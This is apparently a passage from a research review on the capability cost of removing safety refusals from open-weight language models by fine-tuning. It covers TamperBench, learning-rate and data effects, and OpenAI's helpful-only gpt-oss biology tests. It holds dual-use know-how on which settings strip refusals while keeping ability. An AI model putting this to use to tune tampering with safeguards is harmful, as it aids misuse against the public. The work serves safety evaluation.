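Full fine-tuning on harmful examples had a mean score of 0.82 across the models, and LoRA had 0.81. One of the LoRA variants with added wording had the highest mean, 0.84. The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA is too small to matter, so someone who can try many settings gains little by choosing one method over the other. The similar scores do not show that the two methods damage ability equally, because the limit had already removed the versions with large losses. In the experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 lost 11.4% of its average ability with LoRA, but that was with one fixed learning rate.

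The effect of the utility limit is clearest for Qwen3-8B. The most harmful version that full fine-tuning produced scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 59% for the original. It lost 69% of the original's score, or 84% of the original's advantage over guessing. Its StrongREJECT score was still high because StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing text, whether or not it is correct. The limit is meant to exclude models like this one.

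Between these extremes, ability trades off somewhat against harmfulness. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% produced more harmful versions, most clearly for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

### Learning rate, steps and distance

A model's losses depend on how far training moves its weights. If the gradient kept the same direction and the same size g for T steps, the total would be

distance = learning rate × T × g

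Doubling both the learning rate and the number of steps would then move the weights four times as far. If the gradients pointed in random directions, the steps would partly cancel and the distance would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. Real training falls between the two. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient so that each step moves a typical weight by roughly the learning rate. In TamperBench, the product of learning rate and steps could differ by a factor of 64,000 between runs, so some runs would barely have changed the model while others would have moved it very far.

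Moving the weights too far destroys ability because, by the formula ½λa² that Guo and colleagues used, the shift in the model's answers grows with the square of the distance a. Moving ten times as far has a hundred times the effect. Suppose the curvature λ in the direction of training is 100 for refusals and 1 for answers to ordinary questions. A small move then shifts refusals 100 times as much as ordinary answers, but a move ten times as long shifts ordinary answers as much as the small move shifted refusals.

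| Distance moved | Shift in refusals | Shift in ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 0.5 |

At a distance of 0.1, refusals have weakened about as much as in the earlier example with two weights, and ordinary answers have hardly changed. At 0.3 the refusals are practically gone. Continuing to 1.0 only changes the ordinary answers, which have then shifted as much as the refusals had at 0.1. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the last row is rough. Still, the approximation explains how the same model and method can produce both a version that keeps its ability and one that scores 18%.

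*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reaches a similar conclusion without measuring curvature. Adding up its limit on forgetting in a single step gives a limit for the whole run:

total forgetting ≤ C × (η₁√L₁ + η₂√L₂ + … )

Here η is the learning rate at each step, L is the training loss at that step, and C is a constant that depends on the model. The full formula has another term, which is negligible when the learning rate is small. The sum is only an upper limit, and with a constant learning rate the early steps contribute most to it because the loss is highest then.

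Distance is only part of the explanation. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on a set of conversations, using a range of learning rates. They compared the models at the same training loss, meaning that the models had learned the new data equally well. Those trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability.

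To find out why, Rofin and colleagues measured the angle between each model's internal states before and after training. Within a single step, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, but the training loss improved less than proportionally. Suppose that doubling the rate doubles the angle per step but improves the loss only 1.5 times as much. Reaching the same loss then takes two thirds as many steps but turns the internal states a third further. Most of the difference between the rates appeared early in training. A few large steps can therefore produce a different model than many small ones, even when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is the same.

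Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, derived a limit that includes both the amount learned and the step size. If training improves the model by Δ on the new task, using steps of size λ, then

loss of general ability ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. A low learning rate therefore lowers the limit without guaranteeing that the model loses nothing.

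### Changing only the learning rate

The cleanest measurements come from ordinary, harmless fine-tuning. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to classify the stance of Chinese texts, using full fine-tuning on 1,024 examples for 64 steps. They did two runs at each of five learning rates and tested the model on four unrelated tasks covering school science, common sense and simple maths. The table shows changes in percentage points, except for the last column, which gives the share of the original model's correct answers that were still correct after fine-tuning.

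| Learning rate | New task | Mean of four other tests | Worst of the four | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0% |
| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6% |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9% |

With the same model, data and number of steps, the average loss rose with every increase in the learning rate, slowly at first and then abruptly, from almost nothing to 28 points. At the highest rate, the model also failed to learn the new task.

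No single learning rate is safe or dangerous for every model. In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-4B on the same kind of data at 0.00001, the rate that ruined the smaller model. It gained 27.7 to 27.9 points on the new task and lost an average of 4.3 points on the four other tests. This is a good reason to search for settings separately for each model, as TamperBench does.

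Whether a low learning rate hurts performance on the new task depends on what the model has to learn. Lin and colleagues taught models to do medical calculations from patient notes and to match products with shopping searches. Low rates usually gave about the same performance on these tasks as higher rates, and preserved most of the models' scores in maths, programming and following instructions. They also observe that earlier studies reporting severe forgetting mostly used fairly high learning rates.

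In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B to memorise facts about invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on questions about these facts from 53.5% to 83.5% but lowered its MMLU score by 19.6 points. A low learning rate reduced the MMLU loss to 3.2 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. The researchers then tried a schedule that lowers the rate when the training loss is high and raises it as the loss falls. The model learned the facts almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning (83.3%) and lost only 0.8 points on MMLU. Most of the MMLU loss under ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from how the model was trained and was avoidable.

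The content of the examples also matters. According to *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), training Llama 3 8B Instruct on maths problems caused marked forgetting at one learning rate. At a quarter of that rate, the model's average on general tests fell only from 66.89 to 64.15. Training on programming examples improved general ability.

The rule that lower learning rates do less damage has at least one clear exception. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports scores for the base version of Qwen3-14B after one pass over examples of written reasoning. At the higher of two learning rates, the model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 61.8% to 69.3% and its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. At a fifth of that rate, MMLU-Pro fell to 58.6% and IFEval to 40.5%. A second pass at the lower rate raised MMLU-Pro to 69.4%, but IFEval reached only 41.6%.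 After the first pass at the lower rate, the model may still have been learning a new way of answering and doing it badly, which would explain why MMLU-Pro recovered but not why IFEval stayed low. A base model also has more to learn from such examples than a chat model that only has to stop refusing.

### Learning rate and refusals

A low learning rate can protect refusals as well as ability. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that lower rates weakened Qwen3-8B's refusals less when it was trained on parts of Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset. At one low rate, even the riskiest part produced an attack success rate of only 13.9%. For capability loss, the important question is whether some learning rates remove most of a model's refusals before they do much damage to its ability.

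Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Token Buncher*. They trained three chat models on the same 4,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. The highest rate was 50 times the lowest for the two Qwen models and 20 times the lowest for Mistral's Ministral. They then gave the models the StrongREJECT prompts, and a separate model judged which answers were unsafe. The table gives percentages. MATH contains harder maths problems than GSM8K.

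| Model and learning rate | Unsafe answers | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | Relative drop in MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 9.3 | 81.0 | 65.4 | 44.9 | – |
| lowest | 32.9 | 74.8 | 64.2 | 40.0 | 10.8% |
| middle | 65.2 | 36.4 | 45.8 | 38.0 | 15.4% |
| highest | 64.5 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 37.4 | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 5.8 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 | – |
| lowest | 30.0 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 57.1 | 0.3% |
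| middle | 65.5 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 13.4% |
| highest | 68.1 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 45.8 | 20.0% |
| Ministral 8B, original | 20.1 | 73.0 | 52.0 | 42.6 | – |
| lowest | 69.0 | 74.2 | 49.2 | 38.6 | 9.3% |
| middle | 64.9 | 70.4 | 41.4 | 35.8 | 15.9% |
| highest | 70.9 | 43.2 | 25.6 | 38.0 | 10.8% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that this kind of training has a strict trade-off: higher rates remove more refusals but also reduce ability more. The two Qwen models fit this pattern between the lowest and middle rates. Between the middle and highest rates, they gave about as many unsafe answers, but their MATH and MMLU-Pro scores fell further. Ministral lost nearly as many refusals at the lowest rate as at the highest, so the higher rates mainly damaged its maths.

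The experiment tested only three learning rates, with a wide gap between the lowest and middle rates for Qwen, and kept the number of passes over the data fixed, so it doesn't show that the trade-off exists across all settings. TamperBench tried many more combinations of settings and found a harmful version within the 10% limit for every model. The two studies used different models and measures of harmfulness, but together they suggest that much of the loss in a single experiment comes from moving the weights further than necessary.

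The results do not follow a smooth curve, though, since the larger Qwen model scored lower on GSM8K at the middle rate than at the highest. The table has only three rates and no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether this is chance.

### From 64 to 3,000 harmful examples

In a separate comparison, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on either 64 or 3,000 harmful examples, with 70 runs for each dataset size. The highest StrongREJECT scores were around 0.63 with 64 examples and around 0.7 with 3,000. Letting the search use other optimisers with the smaller dataset did not produce more harmful versions.

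Using nearly 50 times as much data raised the best score by only about 0.07. This fits the 2023 results, in which refusals largely disappeared after tens or hundreds of examples. The effect on ability is less clear. The researchers say in their discussion that the stronger versions had comparable MMLU-Pro scores, but they warn in the caption to their chart that the larger dataset "may also hinder capabilities". They give no average loss for either dataset.

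The comparison also can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of how far the weights move. A run can pass over 64 examples many times or stop partway through 3,000, so a larger dataset doesn't have to mean more steps. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the number of steps rose with the number of examples, so the continued fall in MMLU scores may be due more to the extra steps than to the extra data. Testing this would require changing the size of the dataset while keeping the number of steps fixed.

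### What the best of 40 runs can show

Choosing the most harmful of 40 runs is a sensible way to estimate what a careful attacker can achieve, but it is a poor guide to the loss in a typical run. Someone who tries one set of settings could end up with a model that still refuses harmful requests, one that has kept its ability, or one like the 18% version of Qwen3-8B. The average loss over the 40 runs would be the natural measure of typical loss, but the main results omit it. That average would also depend on how wide a range of settings the search covered.

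Sampling error makes the limit uncertain. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 10% drop is 0.045, or 25 of the 560 questions. The margin of error for the difference, calculated as before with a correlation of 0.7, is about 0.032. A measured drop of 7% could therefore reflect a true loss of anywhere from 0% to 14%.

The limit is even less reliable for models with low scores. One of the defended versions of Llama 3 starts at 0.18, or about 100 right answers. Its limit is 10 questions, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 14 questions under the same assumption.

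Selecting the most harmful version makes this worse. Suppose a version of the 0.45 model has really lost 0.06, or 13%. It should fail the 10% limit, but has about an 18% chance of passing because its measured drop is too small. Several of the 40 runs might be like this. Since more harmful versions tend to have lost somewhat more ability, choosing the most harmful version that passes will tend to favour those that passed by luck. Some of the versions measured as losing less than 10% have therefore probably lost more. Retesting only the selected versions on the full set of about 12,000 questions would largely solve the problem with little extra testing.

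Training runs with the same settings can also give different results by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data and repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion weights complied with 73% of 440 harmful requests after one run and 82% after another.

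The gap between the highest and lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 2.3 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.09 implies a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 40 equally good runs would then score about 0.08 above the average by chance. That estimate is too high for TamperBench, because Fraser and colleagues were describing their most variable case and many of the 40 runs use settings that could never produce the best score. But chance could easily produce differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods.

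A lucky random seed in training can produce a model that really is unusually harmful and capable, and an attacker can keep that model. A model that scored well by luck on the 560 test questions will lose its apparent advantage in use. The best of 40 runs reflects both kinds of luck, so TamperBench probably slightly overstates what an attacker could achieve with the same 40 runs. An attacker who made more runs, or who searched for high ability as well as harmfulness, could do better.

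### How well MMLU-Pro stands in for other tests

The limit also assumes that MMLU-Pro represents general ability. To check this, Hossain and colleagues ran four other tests on 48 combinations of six models and eight methods: IFEval (following instructions), MT-Bench (conversation), Minerva-Math (maths) and LiveBench-Coding (programming). MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% in 28 of the combinations. Scores on each of the other tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those 28. The researchers consider this enough to justify using MMLU-Pro alone.

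A large fall on MMLU-Pro usually accompanies wider damage. But using a utility limit means assuming that a model which keeps its MMLU-Pro score has also kept its other abilities. Checking this would require knowing how often the other test scores fell in the 20 combinations where MMLU-Pro fell by less than 10%, which the researchers don't report. The rank correlations between changes in MMLU-Pro and changes in MT-Bench and the maths and programming tests were between 0.46 and 0.69, so a model could stay within the limit and still do much worse at something else.

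In other experiments too, a smaller loss on MMLU or MMLU-Pro came with much larger losses on other tests. When Llama 3 8B learned the facts about invented authors in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, its score fell by 3.6 points on the original MMLU and by 21.7 points on IFEval. In the harmful fine-tuning by Feng and colleagues, Ministral at the highest rate lost 10.8% of its MMLU-Pro score, just over the limit, but 41% of its GSM8K score and 51% of its MATH score. With a slightly looser limit or a more favorable choice of questions, a study would have counted this model as having kept its ability.

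Maths may suffer more because the model has to write out its working. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuned reasoning models can stop producing valid written reasoning while their final answers stay as good as before or improve. Higher learning rates made this loss of reasoning faster and more severe, though there was only one run per rate. A test that checks only the chosen option would miss the loss until it affected the answers.

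An average score can also hide losses within a single test. In one experiment by Cho and colleagues, 3.56% of a model's answers on four tests changed from right to wrong and 3.61% changed from wrong to right, so its score hardly moved. At the second-highest rate in the table above, the average fell by only 3 points, though the model lost almost 18% of its right answers. Some of these changes are guesses that came out differently by chance, but a utility limit based on the total score can't distinguish lucky new answers from retained knowledge.

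Scores on the tests closest to dangerous uses tracked MMLU-Pro scores least closely. Changes in LAB-Bench, which tests practical skills in biology research, did not correlate with changes in MMLU-Pro. Models of this size may do so poorly on LAB-Bench that their scores have little room to fall. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores but by less. A model that fails the utility limit may therefore have kept more of its hazardous knowledge than its MMLU-Pro score suggests.

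## How the content of the training examples affects remaining ability

Training settings explain only part of the lost ability. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more ability when fine-tuned on ordinary Alpaca instructions than on harmful examples, although the Alpaca instructions removed far fewer refusals. Fine-tuning data can reduce ability in at least three ways unrelated to refusals. Short or careless answers train the model to answer briefly or badly. Examples in one narrow format train the model to use that format even on tasks that need a different one. Text that the model would rarely have written itself changes the weights more. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, so it shows that these effects can occur during safety removal but not how often they do.

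### Short and poor answers

The clearest measurements come from teaching models new facts. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) used full fine-tuning to train three small chat models on 9,600 questions and answers about either engineering or recent biomedical research. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and subject.

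| Test | Change in score (points) | Median answer before (words) | Median answer after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU | −0.4 | – | – |

The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the models did not have to write anything. That score hardly changed, while scores on the four tests with written answers fell by an average of 35 points. For example, one IFEval prompt asks for a letter to a friend about voting, all in lower case. The original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words, all in lower case. After the biomedical training, it wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter.

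Across 60 models fine-tuned by various methods, those whose answers shortened most generally lost the most accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.84. Shortening may not be the cause, since a method that changes a model more could both shorten its answers and reduce its accuracy. IFEval scores fell by only 11 points on rules about length, but by at least 55 on rules about structure or required content.

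Other studies confirm that models trained on longer answers write longer answers. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) found this correlation in models trained on Alpaca, Dolly and the small, curated LIMA dataset. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024), models trained on only the short answers in a dataset won at most 21% of comparisons with a model trained on the full dataset. GPT-4 was the judge and may have favored longer text. But the researchers also read 50 pairs of answers and found 33 in which both answers followed the instruction about equally well. In those pairs, a human reader also found the more detailed answer more helpful. However, *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) trained a model on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers and concluded that length was not the main reason graders preferred it to a model trained on LIMA.

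There is less evidence on how poor answers affect ability. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) replaced 20% of a synthetic instruction dataset with low-quality answers and found that performance dropped more than that share would suggest. The same change to a second version of the dataset lowered performance far more. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted examples by several proposed measures of quality and trained separate models on the low, middle and high groups. The share of each example taken up by the answer best predicted whether the model was useful. Both papers studied turning models into assistants, so they show how training answers shape a model more clearly than how much ability a finished chat model can lose.

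Training on harmful examples can even make a model answer more directly. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies to harmful requests from Llama 3 8B Instruct before and after LoRA training on such examples. The number of direct replies rose from five to ten. For the Mistral base model, it rose from five to nine, and the number of incoherent replies fell from four to zero. Ten replies are only an illustration, but they are consistent with the high ratings for specific and convincing answers in the main TamperBench results.

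### Narrow formats

A model can also learn the format of its training answers so thoroughly that it uses that format on other tasks. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) calls this format specialization. After 500 training steps on a task with the answers "True" and "False", more than 99% of a model's replies to an English-to-German translation prompt were one of those two words. When every example has the same format, each training step rewards that format, and the model sees no examples where a different one is correct.

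*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) treats this as a form of forgetting that often happens early and fast but may leave deeper knowledge intact. Shi and colleagues' results are consistent with that. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers that the marking program could not read rose from 6% to 45%. If three quarters of those newly unreadable answers would otherwise have been right, they account for about 29 of the 36 points lost.

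The damage depends on whether the training examples use the same format as the behaviour being measured. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) taught models to answer MMLU questions in one of two layouts, then trained them on GSM8K maths problems. The models became worse at following the MMLU format when the maths used the same layout, but not when it used a different one. Existing chat models also generally lost more of their instruction following when the training format was close to their usual behaviour. Removing safety training with examples in the normal chat format would therefore affect the behaviour that ordinary users rely on, although the experiment did not involve harmful examples.

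### Text unlike the model's own output

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

If the model gives every token in a familiar text a probability of 0.5, the text's perplexity is 2. If it gives every token in an unfamiliar text a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Improbable tokens cause larger weight updates, as the first words of a harmful answer do. The size of the slope, 1 − p, is 0.5 for the familiar text and 0.9 for the unfamiliar one. The bound in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* therefore allows about 1.8 times as much forgetting per step on the unfamiliar text.

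When a model trains on text it wrote itself, the changes to its word scores average to zero. Suppose it chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The more likely word comes up 70% of the time, and each time training raises its score in proportion to 0.3. The other word comes up 30% of the time, and each time training lowers the more likely word's score in proportion to 0.7. The average change in that score is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

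*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) provides some experimental support for this account. It found that answers from language models had much lower perplexity for Mistral 7B and Llama 2-Chat 13B than human-written answers to the same questions. Training on answers from more advanced models also gave better results than training on the human ones. But the improvement may instead have come from those answers being clearer or more detailed, and learning a task better doesn't necessarily mean forgetting less.

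In a closer comparison, Shi and colleagues mixed general instructions into the fact training and varied who had written the answers to those instructions. The average decline over the five tests was 28.1 points without general instructions, 7.5 points with answers from the instruction dataset, and 3.1 points with answers written by the original model. In another version, they left out the general instructions and had the original model rewrite the factual answers before training on them. The decline was then 11.5 points, and the models learned slightly fewer facts. Rewriting can change an answer's length and format as well as its familiarity, so this last result does not isolate the effect of familiarity. All these figures measure forgetting, not weight changes, so the claim that unfamiliar text causes larger weight changes rests mainly on the theory.

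### Harmless data in the mixture

Adding harmless data can therefore protect ability, but the effect depends on the data. When Hossain and colleagues trained models on ordinary book text, the models complied with more harmful requests and lost little ability, though the 10% limit had already excluded the versions with larger losses. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested mixtures with 30%, 50% and 70% harmful data. At every share, filtering out individual tokens gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than filtering out whole examples. Because this result compares filters, it is only indirect evidence about the effect of the share of harmful data.

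*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that MMLU scores held steady for three of four OpenAI models under the paper's own fine-tuning method, while GPT-4.1 mini's score fell under every kind of tuning tested.

### An instruction mixture that ruined MMLU-Pro scores

Fine-tuning on instruction data can severely damage a chat model's general ability. In an appendix to TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues describe testing CTRL, a defence that rewrites training answers to lower their perplexity and then fine-tunes a model on them. The data came from Alpaca, Dolly and from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels. The MMLU-Pro scores of the Llama 3 8B models fell from about 0.4 to about 0.08. CTRL was meant to make refusals harder to remove, so this loss is not a capability cost of removing safety training.

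To see whether the rewriting was responsible, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same mixture without the rewriting and saw the same kind of failure. Their usual MMLU-Pro prompt includes a few solved examples before the real question, and the fine-tuned models repeated the reasoning and answer from one of them.

Removing the solved examples did not help. The CTRL version of Llama 3 8B Instruct still scored 0.08. Some of its answers were wrong and others were degenerate, such as repeating one word or a list of the options. About 20% contained phrases from the instructions for rewriting the data. The version with plain fine-tuning scored only 0.03.

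CTRL is meant to make the training text more familiar to the model, but the scores collapsed with and without it, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to be the main cause. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the training settings or the data sources need changing, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

### Lost knowledge or lost instruction following

These scores are very weak evidence of what the models still knew. A model that copies the same letter every time scores about 0.10, the same as guessing, however much it knows. With 560 questions, the standard error at 0.10 is 0.013. A score of 0.08 is therefore compatible with guessing, but 0.03 is more than five standard errors below 0.10, so the version with plain fine-tuning must often have failed to give an answer that the program could mark.

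A separate check also suggests that the problem is with instruction following. When Hossain and colleagues applied CTRL to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model's MMLU-Pro score dropped sharply, but its helpfulness stayed about the same on the rating scale from the original CTRL paper. A model can apparently hold a reasonable conversation and still be unable to take MMLU-Pro.

Another defence reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's MMLU-Pro score from 45% to 18%, mostly because the model chose wrong answers. Some of the loss came from the 22% of answers that failed to follow the prompt and gave no letter, but a language-model grader that could recognise the right option without its letter raised the score only to 24%.

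Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options would avoid the problem of unreadable answers. This kind of test showed almost no loss in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. But Llama 3.1 lost about a fifth of its MMLU score in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, whose software normally scores the test this way. Unreadable answers therefore probably don't explain every loss. For the mixture of Alpaca, Dolly and BeaverTails, the best-supported explanation is that fine-tuning reduced the ability to follow instructions, but it may also have removed knowledge.

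Whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it matters for judging risk, because further training might bring back an ability the model still has. The distinction also affects the choice of tests. In TamperBench, changes in IFEval and MT-Bench scores had a rank correlation of 0.92, so they seem to measure much the same damage. MT-Bench scores were less closely correlated with MMLU-Pro scores.

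### Public fine-tuned models

Many people publish fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, usually for purposes unrelated to refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared 12 public models with the chat models of the same families, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B. On the average of MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the eight Llama models scored a mean of 9.5 points lower than their chat model, and the four Qwen models scored a mean of 9.2 points lower than theirs. Since the chat models scored only 16.9 and 31.2, these are relative drops of 56% and 29%.

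One of the eight Llama models is the base model from before post-training, not a fine-tuned version of the chat model. Without it, the Llama models fall by 9.0 points on average. The table shows the other 11 models.

| Family | Purpose or training | Fall in general score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Conversation, trained on content-safety data | 12.5 |
| Llama | Writing code | 12.4 |
| Llama | Calling software functions (two models) | 12.0 and 8.7 |
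| Llama | Assessing cyber threats | 9.9 |
| Llama | Step-by-step reasoning | 5.4 |
| Llama | Removing refusals | 1.9 |
| Qwen | Competitive programming | 16.9 |
| Qwen | Checking text against safety rules | 13.6 |
| Qwen | Following instructions, trained on harmful data | 5.9 |
| Qwen | Using tools, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.6 |

Only one of the 12 models was modified to remove its refusals. Its creator edited the weights directly, without training examples. Its 1.9-point loss of ability is within sampling error, since Han and Takahashi scored each model on only about 400 questions per test. The Qwen model trained on harmful data comes closest to safety removal by fine-tuning. Neither model had become much more compliant. Their safety scores fell by 1.9 and 2.7 points out of 100, and the Qwen model accepted 18.6 percentage points fewer harmless requests than the original. The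 large average losses therefore don't show how much ability a model loses when its refusals are removed.

The losses are more consistent with the effects of format and unfamiliar text. Several of the largest are in models that learned to produce code, function calls or safety verdicts. The smallest are in the model with edited weights and the one trained by reinforcement learning, neither of which learned by imitating other people's answers. This pattern is only suggestive, because there is roughly one model for each purpose and the models' data and settings all differed.

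The general score is also hard to interpret at this size. Guessing every MMLU answer and failing all of BIG-Bench Hard would give 12.5 points, but the eight Llama models averaged 7.3, so many of their answers must have failed for reasons other than missing knowledge. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same standing instructions, which may not have matched the format its creator used. They call the general score a weak measure for the small models and rely more on two groups of four larger public models. In these groups, the average fell from 36.5 to 23.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 51.4 to 43.0 for Qwen3.5 27B. At least three of the eight larger models were meant to refuse less, but the averages combine them with models for code and content safety.

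Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models with varied purposes, not a random sample of the models people use. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, 2024) looked at the most-downloaded variants of six chat models and found that many were meant either to improve performance in another language or to reduce refusals. Models without refusals may therefore be more common in use than among the 12 small models.

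## OpenAI's gpt-oss test: removing refusals by reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far trained models to imitate answers that someone else had written, and outside researchers ran nearly all of them. OpenAI ran its own test on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion weights, before releasing it in August 2025. It used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing, then measured what the model could do in biology and cybersecurity. Refusals fell to almost zero. On three biology tests that the original model rarely refused, scores changed by between −4.0 and +0.7 points. These results suggest a small loss of capability, but OpenAI published too few scores on general tests to measure the loss well.

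### How OpenAI made the non-refusing version

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. They added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. OpenAI calls the result a helpful-only model.

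The researchers also trained the model to be better at dangerous tasks. They trained one version further in biology and web browsing, and another on computer security puzzles. Because this training was meant to add ability, measuring how much ability removing refusals took away has to involve comparing the original model with the version trained only to stop refusing.

Wallace and colleagues write that removing refusals in this way can maintain scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but they don't give the model's GPQA scores before and after. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 80.1% on the Diamond version of GPQA and 90.0% on MMLU for the released model at its highest reasoning setting, but has no matching scores for the helpful-only version. "Maintain" could therefore mean no loss or a loss of two or three points. Wallace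 and colleagues also say they had to adjust the training settings slightly, so other settings may have lowered scores more.

### Biology scores with and without the extra training

The main comparison uses four biology tests. One has multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in print. Gryphon Free Response has long-answer questions about biological threats. In ProtocolQA, the model must find the error in a published laboratory procedure, and in TroubleshootingBench it must do the same with unpublished procedures written by scientists.

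Wallace and colleagues present the scores in a chart. A summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on the website Paper Notes lists the values, in percent:

| Version | Tacit knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-120b | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
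| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

Differences of about a point in these values are not worth interpreting, because the sources disagree about which model is ahead on tacit knowledge. In these values, o3, a closed OpenAI model, scores 1.2 points higher than the fully trained gpt-oss. The model card also ranks o3 first, but Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss is one point ahead.

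The original model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. The rise to 62.5 shows how much ability the refusals had hidden. Nobody knows what the original would have scored if it had answered, so the scores can't show whether removing the refusals reduced the model's ability.

The other three tests allow a comparison. Removing refusals lowered the tacit knowledge score by 1.0 point, a relative drop of 1.5%, and raised the TroubleshootingBench score by 0.7 points. The ProtocolQA score fell by 4.0 points, a relative drop of 15%, which is more than the 10% loss that TamperBench allows on MMLU-Pro.

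But ProtocolQA has only 108 questions. Miller's formula, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two versions' results, gives a 95% interval for the change from a fall of 10.3 points to a rise of 2.3. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because each score seems to be an average over several attempts (neither 26.5% nor 22.5% of 108 is a whole number). TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, so it can't confirm or rule out a loss of a few points.

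On ProtocolQA, the fully trained model scored 1.7 points higher than the original, because browsing and biology training more than made up for the earlier fall. Comparing only those two models would hide the possible loss. Browsing added 0.9 to 8.4 points on the four tests, and biology training added another 0.3 to 4.6. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement to removing refusals and adding browsing.

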